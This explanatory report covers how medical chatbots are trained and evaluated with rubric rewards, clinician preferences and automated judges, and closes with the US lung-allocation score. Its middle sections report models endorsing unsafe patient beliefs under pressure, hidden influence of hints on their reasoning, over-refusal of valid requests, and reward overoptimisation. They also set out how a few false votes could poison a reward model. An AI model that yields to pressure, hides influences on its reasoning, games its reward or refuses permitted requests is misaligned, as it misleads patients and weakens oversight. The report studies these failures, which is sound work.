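In another version, the grading model receives the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall. The researchers used this version to train a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, then tested the small model on 1,000 others.

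| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by a model worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics when the model could see a reference answer. Rubrics written without one did 0.3 points better than comparing answers directly with the reference. That difference could easily be chance, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better. Much of the medical expertise therefore seems to have come from the reference answers.

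### Rewards that software can check

If a question has a known correct answer, the rubric needs only one criterion and ordinary software can apply it. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model in this way on multiple-choice medical exam questions, with no new human annotation. The reward is

reward = 10 × accuracy + reasoning format + 0.5 × consistency

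Accuracy is 1 for the correct choice and 0 otherwise. The format score is 1 if the model sets out its reasoning and conclusion in the required sections, plus 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the reasoning. Consistency runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the answer contains irrelevant text, such as words in another language. A wrong answer earns at most 2 and a correct one at least 10, so good presentation can't make up for a wrong choice.

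On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, accuracy rose from 42.0% for the original model to 53.1% after training. A model prepared the same way but trained with a simpler reward for accuracy and general format reached 51.1%. By a language model's count, the trained model made slightly more unsupported claims than the original, 0.76 per answer compared with 0.69. But correct, relevant claims rose from 6.4 to 13.0 per answer, so unsupported claims made up a smaller share of the total.

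Examiners choose questions with one right answer, so exams can have an answer key, but whether a patient should take docetaxel depends on how much she minds the mouth sores it can cause. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that used checkable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and found that combining them worked better than using either alone.

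### A reward with a safety veto

In the chest-pain example, other good points made up for missing ambulance advice. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, designed a reward to prevent such trades. Each question has its own rubric, which produces three scores:

- proficiency, S₁, is the weighted share of the main criteria that the answer meets, such as accuracy and completeness
- excellence, S₂, is the number of bonus criteria it meets, such as empathy
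- safety, S₃, is the number of violations, such as toxic advice or a serious fabrication

When two answers compete, the one with fewer violations wins. If they tie, the one with higher proficiency wins, and excellence decides only if they tie again. This is the strict priority rule from the last section. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the researchers also define

reward = min(S₁ + a × S₂, 1 + m) − k × S₃

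Here *a* is the value of each bonus, *m* is the most by which bonuses can raise the reward above 1, and *k* is the penalty for each violation. The penalty must be at least 1 + *m*, the most an answer can get from proficiency and excellence together.

Suppose *a* is 0.1, *m* is 0.2 and *k* is 1.5. Answer A has a proficiency of 0.7, one bonus and no violations, so its reward is 0.8. Answer B has a proficiency of 1, three bonuses and one violation. Its positive score would be 1.3, but the limit reduces it to 1.2, and the penalty lowers the reward to −0.3, which is less than A's. If the penalty were only 0.3, B would have the higher reward, at 0.9.

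The reward doesn't fully reproduce the order of priorities. If one safe answer has a proficiency of 0.80 and no bonus, and another has 0.75 and one bonus, the first ranks higher under the comparison rule. But its reward is 0.80, compared with 0.85 for the second, so training favors the second.

The veto is also weaker in training than in a comparison of two answers, because training maximises the average reward. If one style of answering always scores 0.80 without a violation, and another scores 0.90 but incurs a violation penalty of 1.5 in 5% of answers, the second averages 0.90 − 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.825, so training favours it. A larger penalty would reverse this result, but any finite penalty allows some risk of a violation in return for better answers.

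The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), adds another gap. The chatbot writes eight answers to each question, and those that score above the group's average become more likely. If all eight contain one violation, the penalty lowers their scores equally and doesn't change which ones training encourages.

The result also depends on what counts as a violation. One answer about prenatal screening falsely claimed "15+ years" of experience reviewing such reports, which could make a worried couple trust it too much. Another lost because it said blood tests "confirm the diagnosis" of acute pancreatitis, which counted as an unauthorised diagnosis under the rubric. Yet doctors do diagnose pancreatitis from typical pain and sufficiently raised enzymes. Here the veto enforces a policy about how chatbots should speak, and it can outweigh any amount of useful information.

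### What the ProMedical results measure

Geng and colleagues started with 823,703 questions from nine public datasets and kept about 52,000. Three language models wrote the answers. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons of these answers on one criterion at a time. The model receives the criterion along with the question and answer, so it can prefer one answer for accuracy and another for safety.

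The test set has 795 other questions. Licensed physicians checked the answers against every criterion in a double-blind review, and their agreement was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.88.

The paper's abstract reports that training improved the chatbot's accuracy by 22.3% and its safety compliance by 21.7%. These figures match the reward model's percentage-point gains, not the chatbot's. The original Qwen3-8B model ranked 64.30% of answer pairs correctly, and the reward model built from it ranked 86.55% correctly. On safety alone, the figure rose from 65.64% to 87.39%. The relative improvements are about 35% and 33%. The safety result comes from 230 comparisons, so the reward model ranked about 50 more of them correctly than the original model did.

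Geng and colleagues report that answers from their chatbot, trained with GRPO, scored 76.39 on their own test, compared with 69.5 to 71.8 for chatbots trained using three other sources of medical rewards. When they used DPO instead, with preferences based on the same rubrics, the score was 72.05. They think DPO did worse because its fixed pairs of answers gave the chatbot no chance to explore and correct itself.

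The veto's contribution is harder to judge. The researchers report that the reward model's safety score fell from 90.26 to 82.65 when they replaced the veto with an ordinary penalty. But their main results give 90.26 as the model's score for proficiency and 87.39 as its score for safety in comparisons. If someone mixed up the columns, the experiment doesn't show that the veto improved the safety score.

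### How human is the signal?

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the ProMedical rubrics, and GPT-4.1 marked which criteria each answer met. Physicians supplied the instructions, and they corrected rubrics in batches of 500. The corrections from each batch served as examples for the next, until 96.4% of the rubrics passed the physicians' review.

One question, about an aunt with liver cancer, addressed the chatbot as a doctor. Gemini's rubric made it a violation for the answer to say that it came from an AI. The physicians reviewing the rubric reversed this because such a statement protects the reader. If a similar mistake got into a rubric that no physician checked, the reward would have penalized honesty about being an AI as heavily as dangerous medical advice.

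GPT-4.1's marks agreed with the experts' 93.2% of the time. If this rate applies to each criterion, an answer marked on 20 criteria gets 1.4 wrong marks on average. Most would matter little, since a typical proficiency criterion has a weight of 0.02 to 0.05, but a single wrong mark for safety can give the best answer the lowest score. Geng and colleagues report that 64% of the errors were false alarms, which they define as acceptable answers flagged as violations, but they conclude from this that the grader was too lenient. Their definition implies that it was too strict, so it is unclear whether the errors made the training signal too strict or too lenient.

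Physicians can have a larger role, as in *ClinAlign* (2026), where GPT-5.1 drafts rubrics for real medical questions and physicians refine them. The researchers then turn recurring patterns into general principles, which they use to score answers to new questions. This extends the physicians' work to more data, but someone still has to check that a principle suits each new case.

Even when physicians write the criteria, they often disagree about whether an answer meets them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had marked the same answer on the same criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, compared with about 35% expected by chance given that they marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Even so, a grading model that matches one physician's marks will often differ from another's.

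Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they mark, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Fuller case descriptions might therefore make judgements more consistent, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

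### Training and testing on similar criteria

A chatbot can learn habits that rubrics reward, such as listing warning signs, whether or not they help the reader. Its score will still rise if the test uses similar rubrics. *GAPS* (2025) makes the related criticism that HealthBench's criteria and weights have no stated basis in medical evidence. A high score shows that an answer meets the physicians' criteria, but those criteria could be wrong.

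Results from Gunjal and colleagues give this objection some support. When they trained on other medical questions and tested on HealthBench, rubric rewards improved scores by up to 31% compared with a plain rating. When the training questions also came from HealthBench, the best improvement was 50%. The experiments differed in other ways, so shared questions may not explain the whole increase. Training on the physicians' own criteria also worked no better than training on model-written ones, which suggests that the chatbot gained little from learning from the same people who wrote the test.

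Geng and colleagues used the same procedure to build their test and their training data, so the test's rubrics favour the qualities their chatbot was rewarded for in training. But the chatbot also scored 53.64 on HealthBench, compared with 47.41 for the best of the three alternatives. This 6.2-point lead was larger than its 4.6-point lead on their own test, which is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond one set of rubrics, though both tests still score text against a list of criteria.

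A similar problem can arise when one company develops both the test and a system being tested. Vishwanath and colleagues compared general chatbots with specialised clinical tools. In the study's published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark (HealthBench), the grading model and one of the leading chatbots. In response, the researchers had 12 physicians grade answers to 100 real queries from clinicians without knowing which system had written each one. The general chatbots averaged 3.52 to 3.62 out of 4 and the clinical tools 3.17 to 3.24, so the original ranking of the two groups held. The reviewer replied that this human evaluation should be the main evidence and HealthBench a supplement. The same kind of test, applied to a chatbot before and after rubric training, would show whether physicians notice the improvement measured with the rubrics.

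None of these projects reports using patients as judges. Some of the ProMedical questions come from online conversations between patients and doctors, but physicians and language models decided what counted as a good reply. A rubric that rewards recommending docetaxel gives the same points whether or not the patient would accept severe mucositis for a better chance of survival. Patients could add their own criteria, such as whether the answer includes how common the side effect is and a question about how much they would mind it.

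## Are the answers people prefer the safe ones, and can models exploit the difference?

Training on clinicians' comparisons makes a chatbot safer only if clinicians tend to choose the safer answer. A research group in Lausanne tested this on MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. The clinicians also rate each answer from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 means the answer could mislead or leaves out something important, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading.

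In the group's first paper, *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries made 18,685 comparisons of answers from 13 models. The second, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), analysed 26,804 comparisons. Both papers conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety, but they draw on the same platform, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

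### Preference scores and failure rates

The second paper gives results for 12 of the 13 models. The preference score comes from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons. The other figures are the shares of ratings at −1 or below.

| Model | Preference score | Failed on harmlessness | Failed on accuracy | Read ECG images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | no |
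| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | no |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | no |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | no |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | no |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | no |
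| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | no |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | yes |

The top two models are 0.09 points apart, so the formula predicts that clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS to Gemini 2.5 Flash 52% of the time. Yet GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness two and a half times as often as Gemini. Across the 12 models, the correlation between preference score and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, so a model's rank barely predicts how often its answers are harmful. One of the paper's charts shows a correlation of −0.61, which doesn't match the table.

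However, the models did not all answer the same questions. Five of them had to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, and those five have the highest failure rates for accuracy. The two rates of 0.0% are probably based on few ratings. For Llama 3.3 70B, the confidence interval for average accuracy runs from 1.01 to 2.32, and its upper end is above the top of the scale.

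Failure rates differed much more between specialties than between models. Clinicians failed 89.9% of 1,226 answers about ECGs for harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 38.2% of 1,360 in pathology, 3.6% of 2,084 in reproductive health and 0.5% of 218 in endocrinology. None of the 41 answers in general surgery failed, but with so few answers the true rate could still be about 7%.

An overall ranking hides such differences. Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot on 900 endocrinology questions and 100 ECGs, and it fails at the rates above. Its overall failure rate would be about 9%, even though it fails on most of the ECGs and almost none of the endocrinology questions.

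### How a harmful answer wins

For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could check each clinician's choice against that clinician's own ratings. The preferred answer was rated lower for harmlessness in only 4.0% of cases and lower for accuracy in 2.1%. Elhassan and colleagues put more weight on the 46.0% of cases in which the preferred answer was rated no higher for harmlessness, but nearly all of these were ties. When the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the answer they had rated safer about 93% of the time.

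Individual clinicians therefore seldom chose an answer they considered more dangerous. Some of this agreement between preferences and safety ratings may be a halo effect, in which a clinician who likes an answer rates it highly on everything. Even so, the evidence suggests that clinicians do not knowingly trade safety for style.

A harmful answer can win a comparison because the comparison is only relative. If two answers to a man with chest pain both fail to mention an ambulance, the better organised one wins, and the reward model learns to score good organisation higher. Similarly, an answer rated −1 beats one rated −2. The fitted scores have no zero point, so they can't show that the winning answer is unsafe.

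When two answers are equally safe, clinicians choose between them on other qualities. The researchers predicted clinicians' choices from different sets of features and measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model no better than a constant guess and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Ratings for accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588, and all the features together gave 0.731. The researchers describe this as surface features slightly outweighing safety, but the two sets overlap heavily, since their separate figures add up to far more than the combined one. Completeness can also affect safety, for example when an answer leaves out the advice to call an ambulance.

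*MeditronFO* (2026) shows a similar pattern with automated judges. It trained six models on medical material and compared each with its original version on 516 questions. Five of the six beat their original versions, one of them in 89.7% of comparisons. The largest gains were in clarity and completeness, while safety produced the most ties, so a model can win about 90% of comparisons without being much safer.

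To correct for this, Elhassan and colleagues reversed a vote whenever the clinician had rated the losing answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. They then fitted the ranking again, and several models changed places. But the rule can reverse at most about 6% of votes, and it does nothing when both answers are dangerous. The researchers also didn't test whether the new ranking predicts safety on other questions. Reporting failure rates for each specialty addresses these gaps more directly, because a hospital can then refuse to use a model for ECGs no matter how often clinicians prefer its answers.

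### When a higher score means a worse answer

The models discussed so far had not been trained on these particular preferences. Training adds a problem, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that score well only because the reward model is mistaken. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with general chatbot tasks. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then trained chatbots to score well on the smaller models and used the large one to measure true quality.

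True quality rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the chatbot's drift from its starting point, as measured in the RLHF penalty, quality under reinforcement learning followed

R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. They also tested a simpler method, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. The curve was then

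R = d × (α − β × d)

with a drift of log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Quality peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 3, or the best of about 22,000, quality is down to 0.75.

Random errors in the reward model alone can't explain the fall. If the errors and true quality are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, so quality still rises, though more slowly than the score. A fall requires a worse kind of error, such as relying on a pattern that held in the training data but fails outside it. For example, clinicians may prefer answers that list three warning signs to those that list none. A chatbot trained heavily on that pattern might list forty, making the advice to call an ambulance hard to find.

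Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the fall. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. This could be a problem for hospitals that have collected few judgements, although the threshold may differ for medical questions. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 judging quality.

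The usual remedy is to limit drift. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing drift had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve true quality at any given amount of drift. A limit therefore helps only if developers know roughly how much drift is possible before true quality starts to fall, and they can't learn that from the score they are training on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier studies rarely examined how much drift a given set of preference data can support.

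Another remedy is to use several reward models. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as a way to account for uncertainty. Suppose three reward models score one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 and another 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The averages are equal, but a cautious rule that uses the lowest score picks the second answer. This protects against errors that the models don't share, but if all three learned from clinicians who like long answers, they will all overrate length.

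### A medical check on the learned score

Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, provide some medical evidence. They replaced human preferences with a score based on a database of drugs, diseases and body functions. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each question, the scorer ranked them, and the researchers trained the model on the resulting pairs using a method related to DPO. They repeated the cycle with new answers each time. In simplified form, the score is

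score = normal body function × plausibility × (1 − drug interaction risk)

Because the score is a product, an answer with an interaction risk of 0.9 can get at most a tenth of the full score, however good the rest of it is. This resembles the safety veto described in the previous section.

The researchers compared the new model with one trained on 5,000 human preferences. In a blinded review, five clinicians found physiologically impossible statements in 14.1% of the preference-trained model's answers and 5.1% of the new model's. The share of answers that passed the scorer's own safety test rose from 69.5% to 90.8%, and the share that passed a separate rule-based check rose from about 65% to 86.4%.

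If the model had mainly learned to exploit the scorer, the learned measure should have risen much more than the separate one. The two rose by almost the same amount, so overoptimisation had probably not occurred. But the rule-based check and the scorer both use the DrugBank database, so errors in it would affect both. The test scenarios were also synthetic. Comparing finished models can't show where quality would peak, which would require blinded ratings by physicians at many points during training.

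The scorer ignores drug names it can't match with confidence, so a model might avoid an interaction penalty by writing "a blood pressure tablet" instead of naming the drug. Clinicians could notice this by reading the answers, but not from a higher score.

### Agreeing with a mistaken patient or doctor

A model can please a judge by agreeing with them. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested 20 models on 600 conversations in which a patient argues over five turns for an unsafe belief, such as that it is fine to take two products containing the same painkiller. A physician reviewed the safe position in every case, and a language model judged the answers.

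| Turn | What the patient does | Answers supporting the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles or videos | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The models usually gave safe advice at first, so ignorance can't explain most of the later failures. At the third turn, 46.3% of answers were noncommittal, so the dip in unsafe answers there isn't a recovery. The arguments always came in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of citing an article from the effect of asking for the fourth time. The judge counted an answer that supported the belief as unsafe even if it included warnings, which raises the unsafe rates. On a sample of 100 conversations, the judge and two human annotators agreed 92.5% of the time on average.

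GPT-5.4-Mini supported the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its answers and at least once in half of its conversations, while Gemma-3-4B did so in 67.9% of its answers and in nearly every conversation. Telling a model not to give in to pressure reduced the average rate from 58.0% to 43.9%. Letting models reason before answering delayed the first unsafe answer by 1.8 turns for one model but brought it forward by 0.4 turns for another.

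Suggestions from a doctor or a document can have a similar effect. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, gave seven models 1,804 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to a particular answer. The seven kinds of hint included a user's suggestion, a highlighted option and a supposed clinical guideline. They recorded how often a model switched to the suggested answer, and whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint's influence.

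GPT-4o had the highest accuracy without hints (82.8%) and resisted hints better than most, but it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 20–30% of the time. A doctor reading such reasoning could mistake a repetition of their own suggestion for an independent opinion. Ji and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and their combined measure of safety, which they interpret as a trade-off. With only seven models, this correlation could easily be due to chance.

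In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would go along with false claims about facts that the models demonstrably got right. They asked the models to argue that a drug was safer than the same drug under its brand name, for example that acetaminophen was safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each complied with all 50 requests, Llama3-8B complied with 47, and Llama3-70B refused 21. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

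The remedies worked well in this narrow setting. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of 50 requests and explained why. After training on 300 examples, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, up from 12. But it then complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a similarly trained Llama3-8B complied with only 12. Chen and colleagues say the training did not cause over-refusal. Refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault in a clinic, although 20 requests are too few for a precise estimate.

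Chen and colleagues blame training for helpfulness, but neither they nor Joy and Farhan tested that explanation. Both studies examined finished models, whose behaviour could also come from their initial training text or from training to follow instructions. Researchers would have to test the same model on the same conversations immediately before and after preference training to trace the fault to it. It probably also matters who supplies the preferences. A patient who wants antibiotics may reward a chatbot for agreeing, whereas a clinician comparing answers to a written case has no mistaken belief for the chatbot to agree with.

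### Longer and more confident answers

Outside medicine, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that reward training with GRPO doubled a general chatbot's average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or parts of words). When the developers changed the reward to take length into account, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the model's score on a chat test rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the extra length was not needed for the improvement.

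In the MOOVE comparisons, winning answers were longer than losing ones on average, a preference that such training could exploit. Long answers also failed on harmlessness more often, in 49.7% of ratings compared with 22.6% for short ones. This doesn't show that length causes harm, because harder questions may need longer answers. Both rates are also higher than that of any model in the table above. Unless the thirteenth model did very badly, the two analyses must have used different data or counted failures differently.

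Correcting for length doesn't necessarily prevent overoptimisation. In the 2024 study of DPO-like methods, a length correction changed the balance between drift and win rate, but quality still fell with too much training, and the correction may have made the decline worse. When length no longer raises the reward, training can exploit another feature.

Confidence could be such a feature, but the evidence from MOOVE is weaker. Clinicians chose the answer with the lower rating for handling uncertainty in only 4.0% of 3,807 comparisons. Refusals and advice to seek further care barely predicted their choices, though such answers were rare. These results suggest that clinicians don't penalize caution. The results can't show that clinicians recognize false confidence, because a clinician who believes a confident mistake will both prefer it and rate it as accurate. A better test would show clinicians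 two versions of an answer with the same known error, one confident and one hesitant.

### What automated judges miss

Most of the medical rewards in the last section used a language model to mark answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine such models with ten physicians. Its benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 exam-style questions with five answers each. On the 200 questions that all the physicians marked, the best model agreed with the physicians' majority almost as closely as an individual physician did (kappa 0.694 compared with 0.709).

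Physicians were more willing than most automated judges to say they couldn't judge an answer. They abstained on about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine automated judges abstained on about 0.5% or less overall, and two of the strongest never did. A reward built on the automated judges' marks would treat guesses about hard questions as no less reliable than marks for easy ones.

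Adding judges barely helped. The best vote among five models had a kappa of 0.695, even though the researchers had picked the combination that did best on those same questions. This makes using several reward models less promising, at least when they tend to make the same mistakes.

An automated judge can also agree with medical experts much more in one language than in another. *HealMed* (2026) compared their scores on 45 answers per language. Concordance, which is 1 when the scores are identical, was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese.

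Harmful omissions are even harder to detect, because a judge has to notice what is missing. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) had two language models score answers for the harm caused by omitting information the user needed. One used a detailed physician-written checklist and flagged 551 answers. The other, a quicker judge, gave 477 of these (86.6%) a score of zero for omission harm. Training a chatbot on the quicker judge's scores would not reward it for supplying the missing information.

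The checklist evaluator was not a physician and may have been too strict. When two physicians scored 100 answers with the quicker judge's rubric, they agreed with that judge about as well as with each other, or better. Gringras concludes that the rubric is at fault, because it limits the penalty for a refusal if the answer also refers the user to help. A better judge, or a human one, would make the same error with the same rubric. But only seven of those 100 answers also had checklist scores, so we can't tell from the physicians' scores which evaluator was right about the 477.

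This limits what an expert audit can do. Physicians who check whether a judge has applied a rubric correctly will find the judge's mistakes but not what the rubric leaves out. They could find those omissions if they first wrote down what the patient needed to know, without seeing the rubric, and then checked whether the answer included it.

### False and interested feedback

All these errors can occur even when everyone is trying to judge fairly, but some of the people or companies that supply feedback have an interest in the result. A drug company may want a chatbot to favour its product, and a developer may want its own model to win.

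A few false votes can change which answers a reward model scores higher if they all concern one subject. Suppose 100 of MOOVE's 26,804 comparisons were about one drug, and clinicians chose the answer that warned of its side effects in 80 of them. Adding 60 false votes for the other answer would produce a tie, so the reward model would no longer score the warning higher. As with the mislabelled glucose records, the errors wouldn't cancel out because they are all in the same direction. The false votes would make up about 0.2% of the data and hardly change the model's overall accuracy.

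Automated judges can be biased without anyone intending it. In MedQADE, four of the five models that judged their own answers marked them correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth marked its own answers correct 4 points less often. Philipp and colleagues compared marks for the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain the gap. A developer that uses its own model to reward a new version may therefore train the new version to repeat the old one's mistakes.

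Using another company's model as the judge removes this direct interest but can change the standard. In Gringras's tests with identical rubrics, Google's judge models found the least omission harm and Anthropic's found the most. Developers need physicians' scores for some of the same answers to know which standard is closer to clinical judgement.

MOOVE hides the models' names, which prevents clinicians from voting for a brand, although someone who knows a model's style may still recognise it. A platform could also limit how many votes each person casts on one subject and ask physicians to review subjects where votes suddenly shift. Elhassan and colleagues did not add false votes to see how many it would take to change their ranking. This test would need only a copy of the existing data.

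## What happened when elicited values were used to allocate organs?

A formula that ranks people for donor organs helps decide who gets one, whereas a chatbot's reward model affects patients through what they read. Since 9 March 2023, the United States has ranked candidates for donated lungs by a Composite Allocation Score. The score adds points for how soon a candidate is likely to die without a transplant, how long they are likely to live with one, how hard they are to match, whether they are a child or a previous organ donor, and how far away the lungs are.

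The score is a negotiated formula, not a trained reward model. A committee chose the weights using a survey of value judgements, computer simulations and its own judgement, and no algorithm fitted the whole score to anyone's choices. But like many of the systems in earlier sections, the score combines predicted outcomes with elicited values, and it has been used to allocate organs to real patients.

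The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US organ allocation rules, previously sorted lung candidates into 36 classes. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explained to the network's board that a candidate 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank behind a much less urgent one at 249 miles. A points system removes such boundaries, but someone has to decide how much each mile counts against each day of expected life.

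### Asking which goal matters more

The network collected opinions with the *Analytic Hierarchy Process*, in which people compare goals two at a time. For each pair, such as treating the sickest first and choosing people likely to survive the first year after a transplant, participants said which goal mattered more and how much more, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the results.

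The method treats these answers as ratios, so a rating of 2 means twice as important. Suppose someone rates urgency 2 against survival after transplant, survival 3 against short travel, and urgency 6 against short travel. These answers are consistent because 2 × 3 = 6, and the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. If she had rated urgency only 3 against short travel, no set of weights would match all three answers. The method would then find a compromise of 53%, 33% and 14%.

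The Bradley–Terry model infers how strong a preference is from how often people choose each option. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, people rate the strength directly, so weights can be estimated from one person's answers to a few questions. But the method relies on a rating of 3 meaning "three times as important", and people may not use the scale that way.

The exercise had 196 participants, of whom 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% belonged to a patient group, mostly transplant recipients and their relatives, so people still waiting for lungs were a small minority. Participants took an average of eight minutes to make 16 comparisons. They volunteered after seeing the exercise on the network's website, at meetings or through patient organisations, and Alcorn warned the committee not to treat it as a public opinion survey.

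The table compares their answers with the committee's answers to the same exercise and with the weights in the 2023 score. The first column shows the weights implied by the old rules, estimated from past records.

| Goal | Old rules | Community | Committee's answers | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency on the waiting list | 7% | 18% | 27% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% |
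| Access for children | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Access for prior living donors | – | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency (short distances) | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The community figures weight six groups of participants equally, whatever their size. The groups disagreed on some points. Staff at organ recovery organisations ranked prior living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. The committee's published figures add up to only 91%, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

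The 81% weight for distance is less extreme than it looks, because it comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, farther than lungs normally travel. Alcorn notes that the weight was far lower over realistic distances, though still the largest. As with the pain and function scores earlier, a weight means little without the range it covers, and the survey asked about "placement efficiency" in general.

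### From answers to weights

The committee gave children and distance close to the weight the community wanted, but it gave prior living donors less than half the weight the community wanted. Miller and Alcorn explain that such donors very rarely need lungs and that giving them more points would mean fewer for someone else.

The committee's account of the survey is less convincing on survival. According to Miller and Alcorn, the community wanted urgency and survival after transplant to each make up about a quarter of the score, but their weights in Alcorn's table are 18% and 19%. The survey therefore supports weighting the two equally, but not giving them half the score combined. Miller and Alcorn also write that participants gave biology about 40% and considered it the most critical factor, but it is fourth in Alcorn's table, at 18%. The 40% may be the sum of biology's 18% and the 22% for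 children.

Simulations gave the committee another reason to choose 25% each. Simulated deaths on the waiting list fell from 435 under the old rules to 260 under the equal split. Giving urgency twice the weight of later survival reduced them further, to 231, but the equal split had the best combined survival before and after transplant. Choosing between the two weightings meant deciding whether a death on the waiting list was worse than one after a transplant.

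The committee also applied the survey's weight for surviving the first year after a transplant to expected survival over five years instead. Several participants had commented that one year was too short, and about 90% of recipients were expected to survive it anyway.

The term "equal weights" is misleading because the two measures cover different lengths of time. The 25 points for survival after transplant are spread evenly over five years, or about 0.014 points per expected day. The 25 points for urgency cover one year, or about 0.068 points per day on average. A day of life expectancy lost on the waiting list therefore counts about five times as much as a day gained after the transplant. In the old medical score, where both measures covered one year, it counted twice as much.

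### Scoring two candidates

Each part of the score has a rating from 0 to 100, and the score is the sum of the ratings multiplied by their weights:

score = 0.25 × urgency + 0.25 × later survival + … + 0.10 × efficiency

The urgency rating rises fastest for people with the least time left. Miller and Alcorn justify this by noting that a day's delay takes a quarter of the remaining time from someone who can wait four days, but only 1% from someone who can wait a hundred. The rating for later survival rises linearly. Children get all of the points available for age, and adults get none.

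In a hypothetical case, two adults are waiting when a pair of lungs becomes available. Candidate A needs a transplant more urgently and is harder to match, but her hospital is far from the donor. Candidate B is less ill, likely to live longer after a transplant, and close to the donor.

| Part of the score | Weight | A's rating | A's points | B's rating | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25% | 70 | 17.5 | 40 | 10.0 |
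| Later survival | 25% | 56 | 14.0 | 72 | 18.0 |
| Biology | 15% | 20 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Child | 20% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
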